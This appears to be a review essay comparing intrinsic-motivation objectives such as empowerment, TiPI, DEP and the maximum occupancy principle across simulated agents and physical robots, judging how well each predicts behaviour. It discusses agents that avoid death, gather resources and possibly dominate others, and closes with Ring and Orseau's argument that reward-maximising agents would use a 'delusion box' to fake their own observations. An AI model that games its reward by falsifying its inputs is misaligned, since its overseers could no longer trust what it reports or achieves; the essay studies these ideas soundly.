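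All three results are weaker as forecasts because Jung and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted and could adjust the settings until it appeared. They looked for the shortest horizon that produced "the desired effect", and chose the amount of noise for each machine by trial and error. The experiments show that suitable settings exist, but predicting the behaviour would have been harder for someone who had to fix the horizon and noise beforehand. Jung and colleagues also point out that all their tasks involve staying "alive", and that empowerment would not help an agent whose task was to hold the pendulum at an arbitrary angle.

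In a last experiment, the agent controlling the pendulum had to learn how the pendulum moves. It was balancing the pendulum reliably after three episodes of 500 steps. A standard learning program called RMAX, which had an explicit goal, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the pendulum's possible states, but eventually did somewhat better on that goal. The empowerment agent was faster partly because its learning method generalised smoothly from a few examples, while RMAX had to visit each division separately. The empowerment agent's program also raised the score of any action with an uncertain result, which led to some of its exploration.

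### One controller in three bodies

In these experiments the agent moved itself or a machine around in a fixed setting. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, gave agents a world they could rebuild. The world is made of cubes, like the game Minecraft, and each cube is empty or contains earth or the agent. The standard agent has twelve actions. It can move in four directions, take or place a block in any of the six neighbouring cubes, do nothing, or destroy the block it is carrying. It can carry one block at a time. The agent falls if nothing is beneath it, but blocks stay in place even in mid-air.

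Twelve actions over 15 steps give about 15 quadrillion sequences, too many to check. So for each possible action, the agent tried 1,000 random sequences in an exact simulation of the world and counted the different places where it ended up. It then took the action with the highest count, choosing at random between ties. Only the agent's own location counted as an outcome, so earth mattered only because it could block the agent's way or support it.

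The researchers put this controller into three bodies. The climbing agent can step up onto a single block, which is enough to stop the non-climbing agent. The flying agent doesn't fall and can also move up and down. Each agent began on a floor of earth five blocks deep, in a world three blocks wide, three long and eight high, and took 1,000 turns.

The non-climbing agent usually stayed where it was. Any hole it dug would have trapped it and left it with almost no options. Its score was still misleading, because it included places the agent could reach by digging but could never return from. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which an agent can return.

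The flying agent dug downwards and destroyed the blocks it removed, because blocks only obstruct an agent that can fly. It reliably cleared the central shaft but often left the corners standing. Clearing them would have given it slightly more space, but not enough to make it leave the middle.

The climbing agent's behaviour varied most. It usually dug first and then used the blocks to build rough staircases to the upper levels. The hole it had dug also served as a staircase. In a typical run, its score rose until about turn 700 and then stayed at the top.

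Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment each body would have had in the worlds the others had made. The climbing and flying agents each scored higher in a world they had made themselves than in one the other had made. The non-climbing agent scored poorly almost everywhere, and both of the others would have scored higher than it did in the world it had left nearly untouched. The comparison shows that the agents were not simply improving the world for any body that might live there.

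A person who knew the three bodies could have predicted much of this. Earth obstructs a flyer, a hole traps an agent that can't climb, and a climber can turn loose blocks into steps. The study gives this reasoning alongside the results, though, and it shows representative runs without counting how often each kind of structure appeared. A fairer test would be to predict what a new body will do. For example, an agent that could climb two blocks at a time should build steeper stairs.

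### Bridges, islands and caves

Salge and colleagues then added lava, which flows into empty space below and kills an agent in any neighbouring cube. A dead agent's movements have no effect, so its score is zero. In one world, a stream of lava separated an agent that could climb from most of the land. Nearly every agent immediately built a bridge by placing a block over the stream, then crossed. They took the block from one cube back from the edge, because taking one from the edge would have let the lava in.

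The agents build a bridge even though the program contains no plan for one. An agent holding a block can cross the lava stream in some of its 1,000 random sequences, so it can reach more places than it could without one. Picking up the block therefore raises its score, and placing the block over the lava raises it again. After crossing, the agents did many different things. Salge and colleagues suggest that their behaviour varied because the holes and stairs that came afterwards brought only small gains, while the bridge brought a large one. If they are right, forecasts should be more reliable when the gain is larger.

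In another world, which had no safe side, lava spread from one corner every five turns and the agent started in the opposite corner. At first it moved to the middle and dug, built or wandered about. All its actions then had scores of between 55 and 65 places, so chance in the sampling often decided which it took. As the lava closed in, some actions became much worse than others and the agent's choices became more consistent. Most often it put a block on the lava and stood on it, sometimes doing nothing for the rest of the run. Next most often, it dug down, closed the hole overhead and hollowed out tunnels. In other runs it stopped the flow with a dam of blocks and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

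All the runs had the same starting position, body and rule, so survival was highly predictable. The kind of shelter depended on random sampling and on whatever the agent had already dug or built by chance. The agents did not reliably find the shelter with the highest score. Islands were more common than caves, even though an agent in a cave ended up with more places to go. To reach a cave, an agent had to pass through a stage in which every available action had a very low score, and an agent that looks for the best next step will rarely do that on purpose.

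The random sampling had two further, unintended effects. It sometimes moved an agent out of a position where exact calculation would always have kept it. It also made nearby dangers count for more than distant ones, because random sequences seldom reach a place that only one or two exact routes lead to. An agent that calculated the same objective exactly might therefore have reacted to the lava earlier.

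### Two policies in larger worlds

Counting places is impractical when an agent has dozens of joints or a view described by more than a thousand numbers. *Scaling Empowered Agents* replaces the count with learned skills and trains two policies, or ways of choosing actions. The first policy performs many skills, each with its own code number. A classifier network predicts which skill was running from the state where it started and a later state. The first policy is rewarded when the prediction is right, so it learns skills with recognisably different results. The second policy learns to go to the states from which these skills are easiest to tell apart. In Ji and colleagues' terms, the skills measure a state's potential empowerment, and the second policy raises it.

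In each training episode, the travelling policy runs for 100 steps, and then the agent performs one randomly chosen skill from wherever it has arrived. When the researchers trained the skills only from the normal starting point, the travelling policy no longer reliably reached the best places, because the agent had never tried the skills there.

One test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in a walled arena with a ball. When all 42 variables counted as outcomes, including the joint angles and the positions of the ant and ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When only the ball's position counted, the ant walked to the ball and used its skills to kick and dribble it in different directions. In another test, three cubes sat in the corner of a robot gripper's play area, and only their positions counted. The gripper went behind the cubes and stayed there,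 presumably because it could push them into the open from that side. It then used its skills to knock them in different directions.

The theory had predicted the main result of each test, as it had on small grids for the centre of a room and the pushable box. But here the researchers trained real policies on complicated bodies, with five independent training runs (seeds) per test and 128 new worlds per evaluation. Two older methods for maximising empowerment failed. With one, the ant sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the ant had less control over it.

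The largest world was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. The agent sees only part of a landscape with trees, stone, water and enemies. It needs food, drink and sleep, and can collect materials, build a crafting table and use it to make tools. The game lists 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. The agent received no reward for them, but typically reached seven or eight in an episode. The best previously reported result for an agent with only an intrinsic objective was about 5.5.

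The comparison with 5.5 isn't quite even. *Scaling Empowered Agents* describes the amount of training as equal, but for each step counted, the program ran another 0.9 in copies of the game to train the classifier. The number of achievements is also an imperfect guide to empowerment. One variant of the program reached more than nine achievements, but by the end of training its score was no longer a valid estimate of empowerment. In another variant, the estimate collapsed while the number of achievements stayed high.

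The agent gathered materials such as wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training it learned to surround itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. It also dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. A comparison agent, rewarded simply for each step it stayed alive, learned survival skills but none of the more complex crafting, so avoiding death alone does not explain the crafting.

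The two policies did different parts of this. In one episode the paper details, the travelling policy collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword during its 100 steps. Starting from that point, the skill policy then slept, made a pickaxe, planted a tree, collected stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy, depending on the skill. The researchers describe the travelling policy as accruing empowerment and the skill policy as spending it. They also count house-building as a skill. Because the skill policy is rewarded for producing distinctive results, the house is weaker evidence than the wood and the table of what an agent does to keep its options open.

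### Single runs, chosen outcomes and tiny movements

The illustrated examples of tool-making, the house and fighting come from a single seed. The paper also shows agents altering the landscape in the other four seeds, so building wasn't a fluke of one training run. But these pictures come from selected episodes, so they don't show how often the agent built anything or whether agents with houses survived longer than those without. The achievement scores, averaged over five seeds and 128 worlds for each, are much firmer evidence that the agent regularly gathers and makes things.

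A bigger reservation is the choice of outcomes. In Craftax-Classic the researchers counted only the 12 numbers that record what the agent is carrying. They left out health, hunger and thirst because maximum control over its own health would require the agent to have a skill for lowering it. Being able to injure itself to any chosen degree would give the agent more distinguishable outcomes than always staying well. This is awkward for an objective that researchers have often linked to self-preservation. The agent avoids death because death ends its influence, but it has no reason under this objective to prefer good health to a controllable injury.

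Counting only the inventory also makes resource gathering much easier to predict, because an agent scored on how many different inventories it can produce will collect things and turn them into other things. The same objective may explain the building. A crafting table uses up wood and a planted sapling leaves the inventory, so some walls could be a side effect of skills meant to change what the agent carries. The researchers interpret the house as a defence against enemies. Counting how often agents build by day and by night would help to distinguish these explanations.

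In the ant's arena, one variant of the program earned high scores with hardly any movement. It followed the definition of empowerment more closely than the main version did, because its classifier took proper account of the state in which each skill began. With 42 variables available, the skills came to differ by tiny changes in posture, which the classifier could easily tell apart but which barely moved the ant through the arena. A more flexible classifier had a similar effect. During training, the agent using it moved the ball through only 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the main version. In the test that included all 42 variables, the more flexible classifier produced higher empowerment estimates than the main version but worse behaviour.

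Earlier work cited in *Scaling Empowered Agents* had shown that trivial behaviours in a continuous world can reach unlimited mutual information if they are unconstrained and there is little noise. To prevent this, the researchers added random noise to the classifier's input and restricted the classifier's form so that skills had to move the agent away from its starting state. The walk to the centre of the arena depends on these choices as well as on the objective. Someone predicting from the literal objective alone should have given some probability to the ant standing still and twitching.

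### What had been predicted

The prediction that these agents will avoid death dates from 2005, when Klyubin and colleagues proposed giving a dead agent zero empowerment. Under that rule, the prediction follows almost from the definition, provided that the danger lies within the agent's horizon. Results from the bicycle and lava worlds support it. The agent in Craftax-Classic learned to fight and dodge, although the paper doesn't report how often it died.

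Researchers had also expected agents to gather resources. The pushable box is an early case, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* credits the general prediction to a 2015 paper by Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende. This prediction depends far more on the designer's choice of outcomes than the prediction of survival does. The agents in the block world needed earth only to move around, and the flying agent destroyed it. When the outcome is the agent's inventory, only its possessions count. Empowered agents therefore gather resources with some sensors but not others, and someone who knows which variables count can usually predict which.

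The block-world study was the main reason to expect agents to alter their surroundings, and the larger game broadly confirmed this. Predicting what an agent will build requires knowing its body and the materials available. Even that may not be enough, since identical agents in the lava trials ended up building different structures.

Nobody had foreseen the high-scoring tilted pole, the sensors' abrupt change from blob to arc, or the house made of plants and crafting tables. Researchers could explain the first two results after seeing them, and an exact calculation could have revealed both beforehand. The house seems harder to calculate in advance because it appeared early in training, when the skills and the classifier were still changing. Predicting it would have meant predicting the course of learning as well as which states score highest under the objective.

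### An agent with the world to itself

None of these agents shared its world with another agent trying to keep its own options open. The experiments can therefore show option-keeping and resource acquisition, but they provide little evidence about dominance. Early forecasts about dominance differed a good deal. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment with examples that included animals striving for domination. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), a forerunner of the block-world study, predicted that a group of empowered agents would rebuild the world "to their common benefit", like insects building a hive.

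The block world offers some support for both. A second climbing agent could use the first one's staircase and would benefit immediately. A flying agent destroys the earth that a climber needs for its stairs, but it would gain just as much by doing so if no climber existed. The climber's loss would therefore be a side effect of changing the world rather than dominance. The researchers calculated what each body would lose in the other's world, but never ran two agents there together.

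Killing zombies does not establish dominance, though it looks more like it, because the agent keeps its own control by ending an attacker's. The zombies follow the game's script, and nobody measured how much control they had or lost. In the agent's score, a zombie is a moving hazard, much like lava, so dodging it can preserve the agent's empowerment as well as killing it. To test for dominance, researchers would have to add a second agent, measure its empowerment too, and check whether the first agent's gain depended on the second one's loss.

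The result of such a test would probably depend on how well the agents could predict each other. Salge and colleagues cite earlier work in which coordinated agents raised their overall empowerment, and other work in which an unpredictable neighbour added noise and lowered it. They expected that building something together would require attention, communication and a model of the other agent, none of which their solitary climber needed.

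## Physical robots and the people who watched them

Before each move, the agents in the block world tested thousands of action sequences in an exact simulation. A physical robot has no exact simulation of its world, so nearly all the hardware trials use TiPI or DEP, which need only a rough model linking motor commands to the next sensor readings.

### A robot in a cooking pot

Martius, Jahn and colleagues (2014), in *Self-exploration of the stumpy robot with predictive information maximization*, describe the first trial of their predictive information algorithm on a real robot. Stumpy has no legs and travels by swinging its upper part, which rocks its base. Its sensor signals were very noisy, with sharp peaks, whereas the theory assumes small, normally distributed errors. The algorithm still produced several kinds of movement.

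Martius and colleagues show these movements in six videos. In one, Stumpy starts with small motions. After someone moves it to another spot, it travels along straight and curved paths with large swings. In others it turns on the spot, or swings far to one side and brings its top part back just before it would tip over. It also falls a lot. After one fall, someone held the robot up and it stopped moving, so its motion depended on feedback from the ground, although the researchers say it might have started again if given time to adapt.

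The researchers also stood Stumpy in a wok, weighted for stability. The controller amplified a slight rocking until the robot was revolving. When someone stopped the rotation by hand, it started again. This fits the theory's prediction that the loop will amplify a rhythm the body already has. Anyone who had pushed the wok by hand could have guessed which rhythm. The six clips, like the videos of simulated robots, can't show how often each movement occurs.

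### An arm that shakes bottles

A tendon-driven robot arm provides more detailed evidence. In *Compliant control for soft robots*, Martius, Hostettler and colleagues (2016) ran DEP on an arm and shoulder with nine artificial muscles. In each muscle, a motor winds up a tendon attached to a spring. Each sensor value combines the tendon's length with the spring's compression, so anything that pulls on the arm affects the controller. *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots* describes the same arm and adds that every experiment began with the same controller, with all its connections at zero, so only the physical situation differed.

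| Situation | What the arm did |
|---|---|
| Nothing attached | Moved through an irregular sequence of poses |
| Bottle hanging on a string | Settled into swinging the bottle in a circle after 30 to 40 seconds |
| Half-filled bottle, fixed horizontally | Shook it, mostly horizontally |
| Half-filled bottle, fixed vertically | Shook it, mostly vertically |
| Crank of a weighted wheel | Kept turning the wheel after a push |
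| Brush, with a table just above the resting position | Wiped the table, usually without guidance |

The experiment with the half-filled bottle comes closest to testing a prediction. Der and Martius expected DEP to amplify whichever movement produced the strongest regular force in response. In a half-filled bottle, that force comes from the water hitting the ends, so the arm should shake the bottle along its length. When they changed the bottle's orientation, the direction of shaking roughly followed. They call this "piloting" because the object steers the arm. They acknowledge that the explanation needs more theoretical support and that a rigorous analysis is not yet possible.

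They also suggest that the robot can be said to recognise each object. An onlooker could often tell from the arm's movement which object was attached. But the controller stores only its current connection strengths, which fade within seconds, and it cannot compare a bottle with a wheel. The experiments better support another of their points, that a machine can appear to investigate an object without any drive for curiosity.

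The designers also influenced the rhythm. They gave the controller a second copy of each sensor value, delayed by half a second, which favours movements that repeat about once a second. Changing the delay changed how fast the arm turned the wheel.

Wheel-turning had already appeared in a simulated humanoid under DEP, and it carried over to hardware. At first, though, the link between the arm and the crank was too loose for small arm movements to affect the wheel, a problem that a simulation with a perfect joint would have missed. Once the researchers tightened the link, one push was enough to start a lasting rotation.

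Tendons cause further problems. Because of friction, running a series of motor commands and then its exact reverse does not return the arm to its starting pose. A slack tendon can immediately dislocate the shoulder. This never happened in the experiments, even though the researchers had not tuned the controller to prevent it. They think including the spring forces in the sensor values helped, but they had not compared other arrangements. Their graphs cover at most about 80 seconds of movement, compared with 40 minutes for each run of the simulated humanoid, so the trials provide little evidence about wear.

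### Shaking hands with the arm

People could change the arm's behaviour by touching it. In one recording, an operator took hold of the arm after 6 seconds and moved it rhythmically. The arm resisted at first, then followed more and more closely. At 21 seconds the operator froze the connections and let go, and the arm continued the motion. Der and Martius write that at the start of such an encounter the robot "seems to have a will of its own". The arm may resist only because its connections take about a second to lose an earlier pattern. A person who gave way easily ended up following the arm as much as leading it.

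Holding the arm still stopped it, even though the motors were strong enough to move it. DEP amplifies changes in the sensor readings, and a firm grip leaves almost none.

Measurements showed that the timing between the arm's muscles was slowly shifting, although in the video the arm seemed to wipe the table in a fixed pattern. An operator then guided it into a different pattern for about 11 seconds. The arm kept this up for a few seconds after the operator let go, then drifted away. It was fairly easy to predict that the arm would wipe, but much harder to predict its strokes a minute ahead.

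Changing the sensor input could also interrupt the movement. In another experiment, a camera gave the controller the position of the arm's "fist". When the researchers rotated the camera 90 degrees from its normal orientation, the arm stopped, and a new pattern appeared after about 15 seconds.

### Friction in a LEGO robot

Sándor and colleagues built a two-wheeled robot from a LEGO Mindstorms kit and gave it the same kind of controller as the Frankfurt snake. The robot has no learning rule or intrinsic objective, but it shows the effect of friction unusually clearly because the researchers could compare it with a simple set of equations. In one worked example, a wheel stands still when the simulated spring has a stiffness of 1.4, rocks back and forth at 1.65 and rolls at 1.85. The real LEGO motors stall below about a tenth of their maximum torque, so as the researchers lowered the stiffness,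 the torque dropped abruptly to zero and the robot went straight from rolling to standing still.

The equations therefore predicted that the robot would either rest or roll, but did not predict how it would change from one to the other. The forecast of its reaction to a wall was more accurate. The robot reversed when it hit one, without any contact sensor, and did so reliably on rough surfaces. The researchers could also turn it round by briefly inverting the readings of its wheel positions. They tested each length of inversion 50 times and found that roughly a tenth of a second worked best.

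### How people judged a rolling ball

*Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2021) measured how people perceive such a robot. The researchers recruited 24 people, mostly university staff and students, and gave them a BB8, a ball-shaped robot modelled on a *Star Wars* character. A magnet keeps the robot's head facing the direction of travel.

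Each person spent about five minutes with each of two versions of the robot, and the order varied between people. In one version, TiPI kept changing the controller. In the other, the researchers had trained the controller with predictive information and then frozen it, so the robot reacted to its sensors but no longer learned. The robot rolled around a table with a foam border, and people could nudge or block it with a wand. The researchers asked them to find out whether the two versions behaved differently. They gave the robot no apparent job, because otherwise people would have judged its competence by how well it did that job.

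After each version, people filled in two standard questionnaires. The table shows the typical difference between their ratings. A positive number means a higher rating for the learning version, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the version had no effect.

| Quality | Scale | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1 to 7 | +0.83 | 0.007 |
| Competence | 1 to 7 | 0 | 0.988 |
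| Discomfort | 1 to 7 | +0.25 | 0.287 |
| Likeness to a human | 1 to 5 | +0.90 | 0.002 |
| Liveliness | 1 to 5 | +0.83 | 0.002 |
| Likeability | 1 to 5 | +0.40 | 0.038 |
| Perceived intelligence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 | 0.715 |

Scheunemann and colleagues had predicted the difference in warmth and that people would find the two versions about equally competent and intelligent, but they hadn't expected the learning version to seem more alive. The result for competence is uncertain because its 95 per cent confidence interval includes a difference of 0.83 in favour of the learning version, as large as the difference they found for warmth.

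The two versions differed in more than learning. The frozen controller worked through the robot's balancing program, which kept it mostly upright and let it move only forwards. The learning controller set the speed of each wheel directly, so the robot could also reverse and wobble. The controllers also used partly different sensors. Scheunemann and colleagues accept that the extra movements might explain why the learning version seemed livelier. They still think learning was the main reason it seemed warmer, partly because people in an earlier study had rated a learning robot as warmer but slightly less lively. That difference in warmth, however, was not statistically significant. A stronger test would use two robots with the same range of movements, one of which learned by a rule unrelated to predictive information.

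Psychologists use "warmth" to mean how friendly and trustworthy someone seems, so people were in effect rating the ball's intentions. The learning controller received only the ball's acceleration, rate of turn and wheel speeds, and had no sensor that could distinguish a person's nudge from a bump against the foam. The study is therefore some evidence that people will see friendliness in a robot whose rule contains nothing about people. It does not show that the robot sought their company, or which purposes people thought it had, because the questionnaires covered only general impressions.

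In the earlier study, each person stood at a side of the table with no border and had to use their hands to keep the robot from falling off. The learning robot couldn't sense the edge. When it rolled towards people, they did not think it was approaching them. They judged it rather "suicidal" and less competent than the other version. People can evidently read very different purposes into a robot that follows the same kind of rule, depending on its surroundings and what they think it is supposed to do.

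### Does the body predict the behaviour?

Each of these trials used only one body, so they can't show how behaviour changes with body shape. In June 2026, Le Goff and colleagues compared thousands of bodies in simulation, but used parts from a real robot kit and checked that each design could be built. An evolutionary program shaped the chassis and attached up to eight wheels, limbs, sensors and castors. A homeokinetic controller then drove each new robot for 20 minutes in a four-by-four-metre arena divided into 256 tiles. The exploration score was the share of tiles the robot visited.

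Each run tested 10,000 designs, and the researchers made 20 runs for each version of the program in each of two arenas, one flat and one with cracks in the floor. They sorted the designs by chassis size and by their numbers of wheels, joints and sensors, keeping the best one for each combination. The most successful version, which was designed to search for variety, filled about 3,900 combinations per run, while the least varied version filled fewer than 500. The best robots from each version had similar scores, roughly half of the flat arena and 14 to 20 per cent of the cracked one.

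The researchers had correctly expected wheels to do well on the flat floor and limbs to help in the cracks. Among the 100 best robots from each run, most in the flat arena had wheels and at most one limb, while most in the cracked arena had one to three limbs.

The same controller produced very different scores in different bodies. In the most varied collection, the best robots visited 48 per cent of the flat arena on average, but the average across all designs, calculated from the total score, was only about 7.5 per cent. In the cracked arena, it was about 2.4 per cent, or six tiles. Counting a robot's parts is not enough to predict its score, because a wheel that doesn't touch the ground doesn't help. Each design was tested only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

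The score shows how far a robot got but little about how it behaved. In the flat arena, the best robots' tracks clustered in the middle and along the edges, which suggests that many robots dragged themselves along the walls or got stuck there. A robot that only followed the walls all the way round would visit 60 tiles and score 23 per cent, about three times the average. Body shape and terrain therefore help predict whether a robot will travel, but predicting whether it will cross open ground or follow a wall would require a different measure.

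### Little hardware evidence for empowerment

There is little evidence from physical robots that act on empowerment. In their 2008 study, Klyubin and colleagues used a Sony AIBO robot dog in work on how concepts of context emerge. Their pole on a cart was simulated, as were Jung and colleagues' bicycle and acrobot.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2021) came closer to practical robotics in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*. They had models of two real robots, the Fetch and the PR2, lift objects of different shapes, but only in simulation. Their program combined empowerment with a reward for the task and a bonus for curiosity. It looked one action ahead and counted only changes in the objects, so a robot couldn't raise its score just by waving its arm.

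The curiosity bonus was included because an arm that moves at random rarely touches anything, so at first the program has few examples from which to learn what the arm can influence. Dai and colleagues trained their robots using 40 to 60 simulated copies at once, which would be expensive with physical machines.

The forecasts about keeping options open therefore rest almost entirely on simulation, and friction could change them. A program using a frictionless model of the LEGO motor would count many weak commands as separate options, even though none would move a stationary wheel.

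## Different objectives compared in the same setting

A ring that rolls under TiPI and a pendulum that balances under empowerment differ in body, world and learning program as well as in objective, so comparing them doesn't show how much the objective matters. A few studies change only the objective. Several of them test a newer rule, the maximum occupancy principle (MOP). Like empowerment, MOP favours states that leave many futures open, but it produces an agent that rarely settles down.

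### An agent that has to use its options

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that agents act to make their future actions and states as varied as possible. They define the value of a state s as

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ(αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ))],

where E is the average over the courses the agent might take and t counts steps from the present. H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty that remains about the next state once it has acted. The weights α and β set how much each kind of entropy counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. In most of the experiments β is 0, so only the variety of the actions matters.

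Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent that maximizes it can reach the best state and stay there without using its options. A MOP agent is rewarded only for varying its actions, so it has a reason to keep moving wherever it is.

The formula also gives the agent an incentive to stay alive. With α = 1, β = 0 and a world without randomness, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)), where s′ is the state it leads to. If an agent on safe ground always has five actions, it does best by choosing among them with equal probability, which gives V = ln 5/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent is now at the edge of a cliff, where four actions lead permanently back to safe ground and the fifth leads to death, which has a value of 0. A random walker would step off one time in five. The MOP agent steps off one time in 21 if γ is 0.5, and about one time in 7.8 million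 if γ is 0.9.

This forecast depends on how the programmer represents death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give a dead agent only one action, so its action entropy is zero. If a dead agent could still choose among five actions that did nothing, death would score as highly as life, and the agent would step off the cliff one time in five. An agent that maximizes empowerment would still avoid the cliff, because five actions with the same result give it no influence.

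Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out another seemingly small change that has a large effect. Some learning programs measure the entropy of an agent's actions relative to a default policy. If the default is to choose at random, the score for each step becomes H(A|s) − ln n, where n is the number of available actions. The highest possible score is then 0, and the agent can get it in any state, including death, by acting at random. The agent therefore moves at random and has no reason to avoid the cliff.

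### Which agents settle down

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared MOP with empowerment and with the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their sensations unsurprising. In active inference, the part of the theory about choosing actions, an agent has a distribution of preferred outcomes and acts to minimise its expected free energy. This is the sum of risk (the gap between the outcomes it predicts and those it prefers) and ambiguity (how poorly its observations would reveal the state of the world).

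The first test used a grid of four rooms, each with a little food in one corner. Every step used a unit of energy, and an agent with none left died. The MOP agent wandered through all four rooms, but went almost straight to food when its energy was low. The empowered agent, which looked five steps ahead, alternated between the middle of a room and the food, leaving the middle when it had to eat. The free-energy agent also kept to a small part of the grid.

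In the second test, the agents controlled a cart with a pole, and the run ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. The MOP agent swung the pole widely from side to side, while the other two kept it near upright. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) describes the same pattern in both kinds of environment.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained an agent to collect food in the four rooms and made it take enough random actions to match the MOP agent's lifespan. It still spent most of its time near one food source, so greater randomness does not fully explain how MOP agents differ. They also proved that the best policy for their free-energy agent is deterministic, apart from ties. In a deterministic world with no time limit, the free-energy agent behaves the same as an agent that earns one point for every step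 it stays alive, which gains nothing by varying its behaviour once it has found a safe routine.

The three formulas are more alike than these results suggest. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* presents each as a way to maximise entropy under a constraint. Empowerment favours varied outcomes but subtracts the variety that the agent's actions don't control. Active inference favours varied states but penalises those that are unlikely under the agent's model of itself. MOP can approximate empowerment if β is negative, because it then favours varied actions with predictable results.

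*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* argues that MOP has an implicit constraint in how it treats death. When an animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down, which raises entropy. An agent that maximises entropy should therefore seek death, unless the programmer has already separated the agent from its world and given it a set of actions that it would lose by dying.

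The same paper questions the experiments. The agents could observe the whole state of their world, so the ambiguity term in active inference had no effect. Fuller versions of the theory also maximise the entropy of the agent's policies, so an agent that follows them need not always take the single best action.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) addressed both points, though it is not an independent test because Moreno-Bote is one of MOP's originators. The setting was a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and an agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also varied how randomly the active inference agent chose its actions.

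With nearly deterministic choices, the active inference agent lived longest but stayed close to one food source. Its time was spread about as widely as an even split between two of the 25 cells. With the most random choices, its time was spread about as widely as an even split among 15 cells, but it died much sooner. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then chose an intermediate setting at which the active inference agent acted about as randomly as the MOP agent and lived about as long. At that setting, the MOP agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. Allowing random choices therefore reduced the difference between the agents but did not remove it.

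The empowered agent also settled near one food source, but partly because of its limited horizon. It looked five steps ahead, and the sources were eight steps apart, so it couldn't take the other one into account. The researchers didn't try a horizon of ten because the calculation would have taken far longer than for the other two agents. The active inference result also depends on the preferences they chose, which treated all states alike except running out of energy. An active inference agent that preferred the far corner would have behaved differently.

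### Dark rooms and noisy screens

Critics of intrinsic objectives often look for a trivial solution, a way for an agent to score well without doing anything interesting. Each such solution is a testable prediction of what the agent will do. The best-known one for the free-energy principle is the dark room. An agent that tries to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet place and stay there.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, replied that surprise depends on what the animal expects. Suppose an animal's built-in model gives being well fed a probability of 0.9 and starving a probability of 0.01. Being well fed then carries a surprise of 0.15 bits and starving 6.6 bits, so an animal that stays in a dark room without food will become more and more surprised. This answers the objection, but the forecast now depends mostly on the built-in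 expectations, since an animal that expected darkness and hunger would stay.

Another reply is that the world may disturb an agent that stays still. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built an agent on this idea in *SMiRL*, short for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. The agent fits a probability model to the states it has met so far in an episode, and its reward for each new state is that state's log-probability under the model. It has no built-in preferences, so its reward depends only on how familiar a state has become.

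In Tetris, pieces keep falling, so a player who ignores them soon faces a tall, unfamiliar pile, while one who clears rows keeps the board low and familiar. The SMiRL agent, which is rewarded for reaching familiar states, learned to clear rows without receiving any points for it. Other versions learned to avoid damage in the shooting game Doom and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling. In a room where nothing happened, the same agent could meet its objective by standing still. Its behaviour therefore depends on how unstable its surroundings are, which a forecaster can often judge without running the agent.

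Curiosity based on prediction error has the opposite weakness. An agent rewarded for observations it fails to predict can get endless reward from watching static on a television, because static can't be predicted. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent then took much longer to learn the maze.

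The table applies the formulas to an agent whose only sensor is a camera. The agent can make the same movements in a dark room as in a room whose walls are covered in static.

| Objective | Dark room | Room of static |
|---|---|---|
| Least surprise, with a learned model | Stay | Leave |
| Most prediction error | Leave | Stay |
| Predictive information | Score of zero | Score of zero |
| Empowerment | Score of zero | Score of zero |
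| MOP with β = 0 | Same score in both rooms | Same score in both rooms |
| MOP with β above 0 | Lower score | Higher score |

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the last row by making one of their four rooms noisy, so that an agent there jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. As β increased, the MOP agent spent more time in the noisy room. But it spent less time there when γ was high, because an agent moving at random can't be sure of reaching food, and a more far-sighted agent gives that risk more weight.

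The same term in the formula produced what the researchers call a basic form of altruism in an experiment where the agent could open or close a fence around a pet that moved at random. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With β = 1, it was open nearly all the time, because the pet's position counted as part of the state and a free pet made the next state harder to predict. The formula has no term for the pet's interests, so the agent would have done the same for an inanimate object that moved unpredictably.

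### Agents that could fake their observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) extended the idea of a trivial solution to ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent had a "delusion box" that let it replace its observations with any others it chose. They argued that an agent that maximises reward would use the box to give itself the highest reward. An agent with a goal would show itself signs of success, and one that tries to predict well would make its observations easy to predict. They argued that only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment would have no use for the box, because it would learn nothing about the environment from invented observations.

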